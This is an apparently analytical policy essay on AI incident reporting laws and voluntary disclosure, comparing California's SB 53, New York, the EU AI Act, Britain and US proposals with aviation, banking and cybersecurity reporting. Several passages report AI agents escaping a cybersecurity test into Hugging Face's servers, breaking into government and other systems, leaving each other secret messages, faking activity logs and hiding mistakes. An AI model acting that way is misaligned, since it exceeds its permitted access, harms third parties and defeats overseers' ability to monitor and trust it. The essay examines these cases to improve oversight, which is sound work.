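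The policy also has deadlines. Australian officials, quoting news reports, noted that OpenAI would publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those that needed a minor investigation within 12 business days. If OpenAI had applied the longer deadline to the Medicare breach, counting from 12 August, it would have had to publish by 28 August, almost two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But OpenAI decides when an incident is ready and how much investigation it needs, so a difficult case could take much longer.

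OpenAI also decides which safety problems count as incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new internal process in which researchers report problems to senior safety and alignment staff, who decide whether to investigate further. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. It was also still working on a proposed way to report incidents to the US government. Until it has one, officials may learn of an incident at the same time as the public.

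### Candour or damage control?

These cases offer evidence for trusting voluntary disclosure. According to CNA, no general American law requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm, although existing laws cover some incidents. Yet Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations. OpenAI published reports of models that lied and concealed their mistakes, despite the risk of bad publicity. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without his company's email. Dye's model of strategic silence predicts that companies will withhold their worst results, but these companies disclosed at least some bad ones.

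The timing supports a less charitable interpretation, that OpenAI may have been trying to publish embarrassing stories before somebody else did. It acknowledged the wiki activity one day after Reuters reported it, and announced its new policy 11 days after that. It acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after others had made it public. By September, journalists and outside researchers were looking for more cases. Khaleej Times noted that the six cases OpenAI chose to publish had no significant consequences. OpenAI left out the more serious Medicare breach, which it had already told Services Australia about.

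The omission may have been innocent, since Services Australia was still investigating and might not have wanted publicity. But because OpenAI controlled its own disclosures, readers of the six reports on 16 September could not have known that its agents had also entered government systems.

A company also controls how thoroughly it investigates. Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators wanted to examine a wider pattern of activity by the company's agents but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. If the four are right, some late detection is a form of late disclosure. Outsiders can't settle this dispute from the dates alone.

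The evidence suggests that developers reveal damaging information even when no law specifically requires it, and they seem more willing to do so when they think it will come out anyway. Such disclosures help governments understand what went wrong but give them little early warning.

### The incidents missing from the table

The table includes only incidents that somebody eventually revealed. Nobody knows how many others developers have discovered and kept to themselves, or never noticed. The cases therefore can't show what share of incidents companies report or which company is the most honest.

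Suppose company A has 20 incidents in a year, detects 16 of them and discloses 12. Company B has 60 incidents, detects 12 and discloses three. The public would hear of four times as many incidents at A as at B, although B had three times as many. OpenAI's long list could therefore reflect dangerous models, an unusually thorough search, greater openness or more attention from journalists. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports OpenAI's own caution that the six cases don't indicate how often its models behave this way.

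Published delays can also mislead because they cover only the incidents that developers disclose. If a developer discloses half of its incidents after a month and never discloses the rest, its average delay appears to be one month, but the true average has no upper limit because the delay for the undisclosed incidents keeps growing. Even the 29-day delay in the Medicare case is for an incident that OpenAI decided to report.

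The known cases are still useful even though others are missing, because a single well-documented example can show that something is possible. The wiki episode indicates that a leading developer could know about significant behaviour by its agents for weeks without telling the public. Outside researchers Von Arx and Byrd could find it only because the agents had left their messages on a public website rather than on a server inside OpenAI.

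At the Australian inquiry, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company had found no cases like OpenAI's involving Australian government websites. Officials can search their own logs for signs that he is mistaken, but only Anthropic can search its records of what its agents did.

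## Do existing reporting laws give early warning?

Legislators can order a company to search its own records and report what it finds. The United States, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all written such duties into law or tried to. Most of these duties begin once something has gone badly wrong, so they help governments respond to incidents more than spot emerging risks. Two duties now in force can give earlier warning. Developers must notify the EU about very large models and send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

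### The American rule that came closest

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, came closer to requiring progress updates than anything since. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president make demands of industry for national defence. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies would have to report their planned and ongoing training, their security measures, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

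In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make this routine. Every quarter, a company would tell the department whether it had carried out a training run above the threshold or planned one within six months. The department would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company planning to start training on 1 June would have had to report the plan by mid-April, about two weeks before Mulani and Whittlestone's voluntary report. Officials could also have changed their questions each quarter, which partly answers the objection that legislators can't predict what horizon scanners will need to know.

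The US Commerce Department's proposed AI reporting rule never took effect, because Donald Trump revoked the executive order behind it on 20 January 2025, before the department had issued a final version. Some companies probably sent information before then, since the White House announced in January 2024 that the department had used its powers to compel reports, and the department later mentioned a pilot survey it had run that year. But neither appears to have published the number of replies or any findings, so outsiders can't judge whether officials learned anything new from the reports.

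The order also shows that legal duties do not always outlast promises. A president created this duty by executive order, and it lasted less than 15 months. The voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic made in August 2024 survived the change of government that ended it.

### What California collects

California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Large frontier developers, whose revenue including affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, have heavier duties. The law covers a company as soon as it starts training such a model, but the company doesn't have to tell anyone that it has started.

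Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law allows a model card to serve as the report, and the report comes no earlier than a model card does.

A developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

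The most useful duty for horizon scanning requires large developers to send the emergency office a summary, every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. If a company concludes in February that a model it has no plans to release could attack a power grid without human help, the state should receive a summary by about May. None of the voluntary American arrangements guarantees that any official would hear of this model.

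The duty is weaker than it sounds, though. The developer can replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one, and it sends only a summary of its assessment. The law doesn't require specific tests. A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses internal risks, but an analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures. A company could therefore comply by following a framework that committed it to very little.

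The summaries also cover only catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight
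- a model evading the control of its developer or user

A model that suddenly became able to replace most junior accountants would not meet this definition, but a government would want to know about it.

It is also unclear whether the right people would see a summary. The emergency office must restrict access to staff who need to know. It may pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but that permission doesn't cover the internal-use summaries. The summaries are also left out of the state's annual public report on incidents, which is first due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. So some of the most forward-looking information that an American law collects goes to a state emergency office, with no clear route to CAISI's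 model testers.

SB 53 strengthens some promises companies have already made. A large developer must comply with its own framework, so if it promises there to notify a federal agency, it has a legal duty to do so. Because a vague aim to work with government creates almost no legal duty, the law may encourage company lawyers to replace "will" with "may". A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

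A large developer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalty section doesn't mention them. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reported that the original draft allowed penalties of $10 million. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1 million on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes. An investigation and bad publicity would probably worry such a company more than the fine.

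### New York and Illinois

Other states have followed California. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026. The consultancy KPMG, in *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), describes the Illinois law as based on California's and New York's. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, sees signs of a consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

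New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. In the Medicare case, assuming the laws covered the breach, OpenAI would have had to report it 14 days earlier under California's deadline and 26 days earlier under New York's.

The definition of an incident therefore matters at least as much as the deadline. According to San Francisco Public Press, the bill New York's legislators passed in 2025 required reports even of incidents that had only the potential to cause serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's. New York's definition may now also exclude incidents that California's excludes.

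George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center argues that the three states may set a national standard because many developers will probably follow the strictest common rule everywhere. This is plausible for safety frameworks, since a company can publish one document that satisfies all three states, but less plausible for incident reports. A company that must tell New York about an incident within three days has no obvious reason to tell a federal agency as well.

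### What the EU hears

The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must do this within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, they can know this before training ends because they plan and allocate their compute in advance. The Commission may therefore learn of a model while it is still in training, which no American law now in force guarantees. However, the notice is mainly about the model's size, and a developer can't report dangerous-capability results that it doesn't have yet.

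Officials learn more from the model reports under the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's evaluations, risks and safeguards, normally by the time they release the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but it must still comply with the Act and can choose another way to show that it does.

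Developers must also report serious incidents. The Act covers cases in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to specified harms, including death, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. *AI incident reporting*, an Effective Altruism Forum review of several countries' rules, also quotes the phrase "directly or indirectly". The Act requires developers to report without undue delay, and the code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

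Finally, the Commission can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself. These powers help only officials who know what to ask, so they are more useful when combined with the compute notice. An official who learns in March that a company is training an unusually large model can ask in April how the company plans to test it.

The main gap in the EU AI Act is its coverage of internal use. The Act applies to developers that put a model on the EU market, and its preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes if they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer with a secret in-house model that could attack a power grid might therefore include it in a summary sent to California without reporting it to the EU.

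European penalties are much larger. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does it cover internal use? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposed rule of 2024 | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP, under way or planned within six months | Every quarter | Commerce Department | Yes | None, as it never took effect |
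| California: internal-use summary | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Yes | $1 million per violation |
| California: incident report | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in the 24-hour cases | Yes | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
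| California: transparency report | Release of a new or substantially modified model | By release | The public | No | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| EU: notice | A model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, or the developer knows it will | Two weeks | European Commission | Not if the use is purely internal | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU: model report under the code | Release of a model with systemic risk | Normally by release | AI Office | Not if the use is purely internal | As above, for breaches of the Act |
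| EU: incident report | A serious incident | Without undue delay; 2–15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Unclear for models not yet released | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### One attack under two laws

An early test of both systems came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's emergency office said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, records that OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

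Snow's conclusion depends on SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. The agents had attacked another company's systems, and there was no report that anyone had been hurt.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The agents had carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, and both appear in the definition of catastrophic risk. But the damage came nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion.
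- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI had lost control, but again without any reported injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law makes an exception for evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour.

The first three parts clearly don't apply, but the fourth might. Mission Local reported that METR's investigators found the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This looks a lot like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. The law's exception for safety evaluations applies only to the fourth part, and only to evaluations designed to bring out deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped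 Past California's AI Law* describes the exception too broadly when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

California could still argue that the agents' deception didn't demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law doesn't specify how much higher the risk must be or how to measure it, and it's unclear from Snow's quoted remark which of the law's words he relied on. His conclusion is a reasonable reading of the law, but not the only possible one.

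The developer first judges whether an incident qualifies for reporting. The emergency office has to review the reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no explicit power to demand a report from a developer that decides an incident doesn't qualify. The attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to report, and the current attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the attack.

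If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of California's most dangerous model, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first part of the law's definition of a critical safety incident until someone was hurt. The law's whistleblower section uses a wider definition, which also covers thefts that lead to property damage. An employee who manages such risks might therefore be dealing with a critical safety incident under one section but not the other.

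California probably would not have learned of the Hugging Face incident much sooner if SB 53 had been worded more broadly. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were responsible, so a 15-day deadline would have expired on 4 August. The company had made its role public by then. The law's narrow wording matters more for incidents that a company would prefer to keep quiet. Mission Local found that SB 53 also did not cover the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models or the takeover of the German wiki.

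The European rules fit this case better. The Code of Practice lists serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, as a separate category, with an initial report due within five days. A breach can qualify even if nobody dies and losses stay below a billion dollars. According to KQED, OpenAI said the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". The European duty is clearest for models already on the market, so it would have applied less clearly to an attack by the unreleased model alone.

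The law alone may not explain the European notification. The public accounts don't establish which provision OpenAI relied on, when it reported, or whether it considered itself obliged to. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, after the attack. According to KQED, OpenAI also told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, so it may have been notifying officials widely.

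SB 1047, a broader California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required a report within 72 hours when an incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including when a model acted on its own without a user's request. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in being proved right, but the bill's wording supports him.

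### Repairs to incident reporting

GovAI used the attack to argue for seven changes to incident-reporting laws. The laws would cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, more reliable ways to identify whose agent took an action, and rules on which records developers must keep. It proposes a trial of safe harbours to protect companies that report early and candidly. Developers would also have to plan how to fix their failures, with checks that they follow through, and the lessons would be shared with other companies.

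Extending reporting laws to near misses would do the most for horizon scanning. A model's escape from a test environment reveals what the model can do even if nobody is harmed. If officials had heard about several such escapes in spring, they might have been better prepared for what happened in July. Reports from training and evaluation would also help because they concern models that customers don't yet have.

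The case for independent investigations is also strong. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's permission. Mission Local reported that OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether it had responded properly. An official investigator with legal powers wouldn't have to accept such terms. GovAI noted that the EU doesn't require an outside investigation either, or make developers routinely share what they have learned. Google and Anthropic might therefore have learned nothing from any notification the EU received.

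Two of the less prominent proposals, on identifying agents and keeping records, address problems in this case. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents four days after Hugging Face announced it, a delay that better identification might have prevented. The agents had also faked some of their logs, so rules on keeping records would be more valuable if they covered copies that agents can't alter.

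A duty to report near misses could easily produce too many reports. OpenAI has reviewed billions of test and training runs for incidents, and reports on even a tiny share of them could overwhelm a small office. Legislators would have to define which near misses matter, which has proved difficult elsewhere. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework for using the term "severe risk" without defining it. The framework would have left CAISI to develop the missing measurements with the companies it was measuring. The paper also noted that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and that, four years later, a reportable "critical" incident still had no settled definition.

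OpenAI has offered its own definition. In August it called for California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would be a notable change of position, since the company's leaders had opposed SB 1047. The definition would cover the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach, but probably not the German wiki, where the agents mostly wrote on public pages. The proposal as reported would require monitoring, and a company can monitor its models without telling the state what it finds.

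Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment combines the two in one indicator, so it doesn't show how many countries collect incident reports but ignore near misses. It also measures whether arrangements exist, not whether anyone uses them.

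### Who checks?

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a bet that disclosure can create the information later policy will need. The law's supporters never expected it to control AI by itself. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the same case for disclosure at greater length. Governments risk locking in bad rules if they legislate too early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The report argues that SB 53 can ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose their reasoning, and public bodies verify the companies' claims.

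The law relies heavily on trusting developers and provides little means of verifying what they report. Large developers must explain how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to hire any. No official has a specific right to inspect a company's test results or its records of internal use. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group wanted a stronger federal law, but its reading of the statute is accurate on this point. At the hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

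Her remark doesn't show that companies were breaking the law, because a developer with no qualifying incident has nothing to report, and internal-use summaries are confidential. But if the chair of the responsible committee can't tell whether silent companies are complying, the law isn't yet giving legislators the evidence they passed it to obtain.

The Carnegie report acknowledges that much depends on choices California has yet to make, such as which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how to sort incoming incident reports. It also says the state will need to make sure officials receive enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One member of the writing group has since joined California's emergency office, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the advisers now works at OpenAI. These connections bring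 practical knowledge to the report, but they are also a reason to read its optimism about the law with some care.

SB 53 can adapt without a completely new statute. From January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of frontier models and their developers. But the law doesn't require the same annual review for the definition of "critical safety incident", which caused the trouble in July.

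### Britain without a reporting law

Britain has moved slowly towards a duty on developers without creating one. In its February 2024 response to the consultation on the white paper, the Conservative government accepted that the most capable general-purpose models would probably need binding rules eventually, but it wanted to understand the risks better before legislating. Labour won the election that July and promised to seek legislation for the developers of the most powerful models in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for Parliament. Ministers still hadn't introduced that legislation two years later.

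British officials therefore still depend on AISI's cooperation with companies and on reports that existing regulators collect for other reasons. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience called the lack of a general system for reporting AI incidents a "concerning gap". It argued that incident reports could help the government correct its rules, coordinate responses to emergencies, and spot early signs of larger harms, a task close to horizon scanning.

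Existing regulators would miss much of the relevant information. According to UKAuthority's *Thinktank advocates reporting system for AI incidents*, a think tank found that these regulators would collect some incident reports but probably not capture the new kinds of harm that frontier models might cause. Under data-protection law, for example, if an AI agent broke into a British hospital's records, the 72-hour duty to notify the regulator would normally fall on the hospital, because it controls the data. But the developer might be the only organisation that knew about the break-in.

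The centre recommended that the government begin with failures in its own use of AI, which it called "low hanging fruit". Ministers can make departments report to one another without a new law. The government would learn how AI goes wrong in public services, but very little about what OpenAI or Anthropic is training.

To learn that, Britain would need to bind companies whose headquarters and computers are mostly abroad, though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Parliament could impose a reporting duty on companies that sell AI services in the UK, much as British data-protection law already covers foreign companies with British customers. The threat of losing those customers gives the government some leverage, but less than the EU has, because the EU is a much larger market. A company might respond by launching its products later in Britain. A duty based on sales would also be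 hard to apply to a model that a Californian company uses only in California.

Britain can't count on receiving other governments' reports either. SB 53 lets California's officials pass incident reports to the federal government and to state agencies, but it doesn't mention foreign governments. If an OpenAI agent broke into a British public website, the developer might have to tell California's officials but have no specific duty under SB 53 to tell the British government. In the Medicare case, OpenAI alerted Australia through an inbox for security tips. Britain has closer contacts with developers through AISI, so a warning might reach the right people sooner, but it would still be voluntary.

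### Congress and the state laws

The main federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would replace much of the states' existing AI law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bipartisan bill, according to RadarFirst's *FRONTIER Act AI Incident Management*. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a sympathetic but critical post on LessWrong, calls it "a visibility bill at heart".

Under the bill, any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to produce transparency reports and incident reports. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year. These audits would address the biggest weakness in California's law. The bill also includes an emergency power. The bill's main elements don't include regular updates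 on models in development, so it would bring back the compute threshold from Biden's order but not the quarterly questions.

The bill would override state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, including those of California, New York and Illinois. An earlier proposal, GAAIA, would have stopped states from regulating AI development more generally. Having a single federal recipient of reports would help with horizon scanning, because officials in Washington could compare developers and combine their reports with classified information. But if Congress dropped California's internal-use summaries without replacing them, the government would lose a source of early warning that has barely started to operate.

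*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* identifies another risk. The bill doesn't tie the ban on state rules to the new federal duties. Technology companies have challenged disclosure laws in court before, and a judge might strike down the transparency requirements while leaving the ban in place. Developers would then owe transparency reports to neither the states nor the federal government. According to the post, one added sentence would fix this.

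## Would compulsory reports be candid and accurate?

Even if Congress passed a reporting duty and the courts upheld it, officials could still learn very little from the reports. Mulani and Whittlestone kept their British pilot voluntary partly for this reason. Their worry is hard to test directly because the first reports under AI laws are mostly confidential. But airlines, banks and other companies have been reporting unwelcome news to governments for decades, and researchers have studied what they leave out.

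### Complying without informing

A company that must report its test results can run fewer or less demanding tests. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) warned that a duty to disclose safety tests might deter some developers from testing rigorously. In the earlier model of disclosure, a company gains less from testing once it can no longer hide a bad result. A manager could therefore give the testers a week instead of a month, or end the work at the first reassuring score.

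Lawyers can also remove most of what makes a report useful. Suppose an engineer writes that a model got out of its test environment twice and nobody knows why. After legal review, the report might refer to unexpected network activity in a small number of runs. Both versions are true, but only the first would alert a horizon scanner. The lawyers have good reason to change it, because anyone the model later harmed could quote the engineer's sentence in court.

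Some companies interpret a reporting duty as narrowly as its wording allows. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes how American carmakers denied that defects existed and gave confusing answers when the road safety regulator's rules were unclear about which documents on defects they had to hand over. One carmaker later recalled vehicles for exactly the problems the regulator had identified. In another case, state laws excused companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data, and companies stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

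A company that fears being accused of an omission may report everything. Officials then have to find the one alarming page among thousands.

Voluntary schemes also have a weakness, because companies can share good news and withhold the rest. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025. Participants warned that purely mandatory systems risked low-quality reports written only to comply, while purely voluntary ones risked systematic under-reporting of serious harms. Officials can address low-quality reports more easily than under-reporting, because an evasive report gives them something to question.

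### Pilots who report to NASA

American aviation combines compulsory and voluntary reporting. Airlines must report certain accidents and collisions, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which has no regulatory powers, investigates them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) accepts confidential reports of less serious events from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers.

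A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can report it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The report goes to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and removes identifying details before sharing any lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't use the report to punish the pilot. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, such as from radar, it may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will normally waive the fine or licence suspension if the mistake was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

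ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975, roughly 40,000 a year, and Wei and Heim found that it had revealed hazards other sources missed. The number of reports shows that people are willing to use the system, but not what share of mistakes they report or how accurately they describe them.

The design doesn't work everywhere. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. The FAA had involved the industry early in designing ASRS, which may help explain the difference.

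AI companies would be much harder to keep anonymous than pilots. Thousands of crews might have strayed from their assigned altitude on a given day, but only a handful of companies could have trained a model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked a software-sharing site. Kolt and colleagues noted that even the choice of tests in a report could identify the developer. They suggested hiding names from rival developers and outside experts but showing them to trusted officials. This partly protects a company's reputation but leaves the company exposed to the government.

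ASRS also protects individuals, whereas most proposals for AI would protect companies. An AI scheme could accept reports from individual researchers, who are more numerous than companies and therefore harder to identify. But if only six people knew about an incident, their employer could probably guess who had reported it. Labour unions help run another of the FAA's voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions.

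The separation between the body that receives reports and the one that punishes is easier to copy. Like NASA, AISI and CAISI have technical staff and no power to fine anyone. The Future Society pointed out that enforcement powers would damage the cooperative relationships that give such institutes access to unreleased models. A developer might therefore write more frankly to AISI than to a regulator, if it trusted AISI not to pass everything on.

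### Banks that cry wolf

Banks must report customers' transactions that look like money laundering, and regulators can fine them for missing one but not for reporting an innocent customer. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) shows mathematically how this can make the reports useless.

Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transfers, 100 of which are money laundering, and its screening is right 80% of the time. It will flag 80 of the 100 criminal transfers and, wrongly, 180 of the 900 innocent ones. If it reports only these 260, about 31% of its reports will concern laundering. Of the 740 transfers it doesn't report, 20 (2.7%) will be criminal.

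The bank will report an unflagged transfer too if the expected fine for staying silent is greater than the cost of filing:

chance of laundering × chance that officials discover it × fine > cost of a report

If a report costs $50 and officials have a 10% chance of discovering laundering that the bank didn't report, then:

0.027 × 0.1 × fine > $50

If the fine exceeded about $18,500, the bank would report every transfer. Officials would then receive 1,000 reports, only 10% of which concern laundering, and the reports would be no more useful to them than a random selection of transfers.

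Fines can also be too low. If screening costs $20 per transfer, this bank won't screen unless the fine is at least about $4,100. The right fine is somewhere between the two limits, both of which halve if officials become twice as likely to discover unreported laundering. Takáts therefore concluded that governments should lower fines on banks as money laundering becomes more harmful, because governments will then investigate it more vigorously themselves.

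The American figures he collected are consistent with the model. Fines by the agency that receives the reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Annual reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. The agency complained of "defensive filing" by banks that reported transactions regardless of how suspicious they were. But prosecutors also changed their priorities after the September 2001 attacks, so the figures can't prove that excessive reporting caused the decline.

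Italian evidence is more encouraging. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) followed 736 banks in 2012 and 2013, and inspectors visited 325 of them. The study compared each inspected bank's reporting before and after its first inspection with that of similar uninspected banks. Inspected banks went on to file about 18% more reports. High-risk and low-risk reports, as rated by the authorities, increased by broadly similar amounts, so the banks weren't just filing more low-risk reports.

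The increase came mainly from banks that faced disciplinary action after the inspection, even if it was only a letter of reprimand. An inspection alone had little measurable effect. The banks also began to label a larger share of their reports as high-risk, although the authorities' own ratings showed no clear increase in the high-risk share. The banks may have become more worried, or they may have wanted to look diligent. Either way, officials shouldn't rely on companies to rank their own warnings.

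This is good evidence that pressure can increase reporting without lowering its quality. However, inspectors didn't choose banks at random, and the authors worked for the Bank of Italy, which carried out many of the inspections. The study also covered inspections rather than the very large fines that worried Takáts, so both findings could be right.

The comparison between banks and AI developers is weakest on motive. A bank reports on its customers, while a developer reports on itself and usually has more to lose by admitting a problem. The case for low fines depends on the informant being honest and unsure what it has seen. A developer that deliberately hides a clear test result is neither, and a low fine would only make hiding it cheaper. A fee for each report, as suggested for banks, would also have little effect on companies that spend billions of dollars on compute.

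Flooding would also take a different form, because a developer that must file every quarter can't send extra reports defensively but can make each one longer. Takáts cited research showing that the average annual report of a large American company grew from 16 pages in 1950 to 126 in 2000. Americans for Responsible Innovation modelled its quarterly AI filings on the same family of documents, so regulators might want to set a page limit. With so few companies involved, officials could also phone a developer about a confusing report, which is impractical with hundreds of thousands of bank reports. The greater danger of flooding still comes from near-miss reports, because near misses are far more common than accidents.

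### Two American cybersecurity laws

In cybersecurity, Congress tried voluntary sharing first. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encouraged companies to share technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious server. It shielded them from lawsuits over the sharing, exempted the information from public-records requests and restricted how regulators could use it. But a company could share an attacker's address without admitting that the attacker had got into its systems. The protections were temporary and lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress extended them.

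The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 would make companies report the attacks themselves to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026), they would have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. Congress evidently saw no contradiction between requiring a report and protecting the company that writes it. The law keeps much of the earlier protection, since regulators generally can't punish a company on the basis of its report alone, and claimants can't use the report as evidence in court.

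The duties can't take effect until CISA publishes a detailed rule. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), a law firm's alert, says the rule was due in autumn 2025. The government later aimed for September 2026. That month, Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) reported that the agency still had not announced a publication date and might reopen the comment period. So the Act had produced no evidence about the quality of compulsory reports four and a half years after the president signed it.

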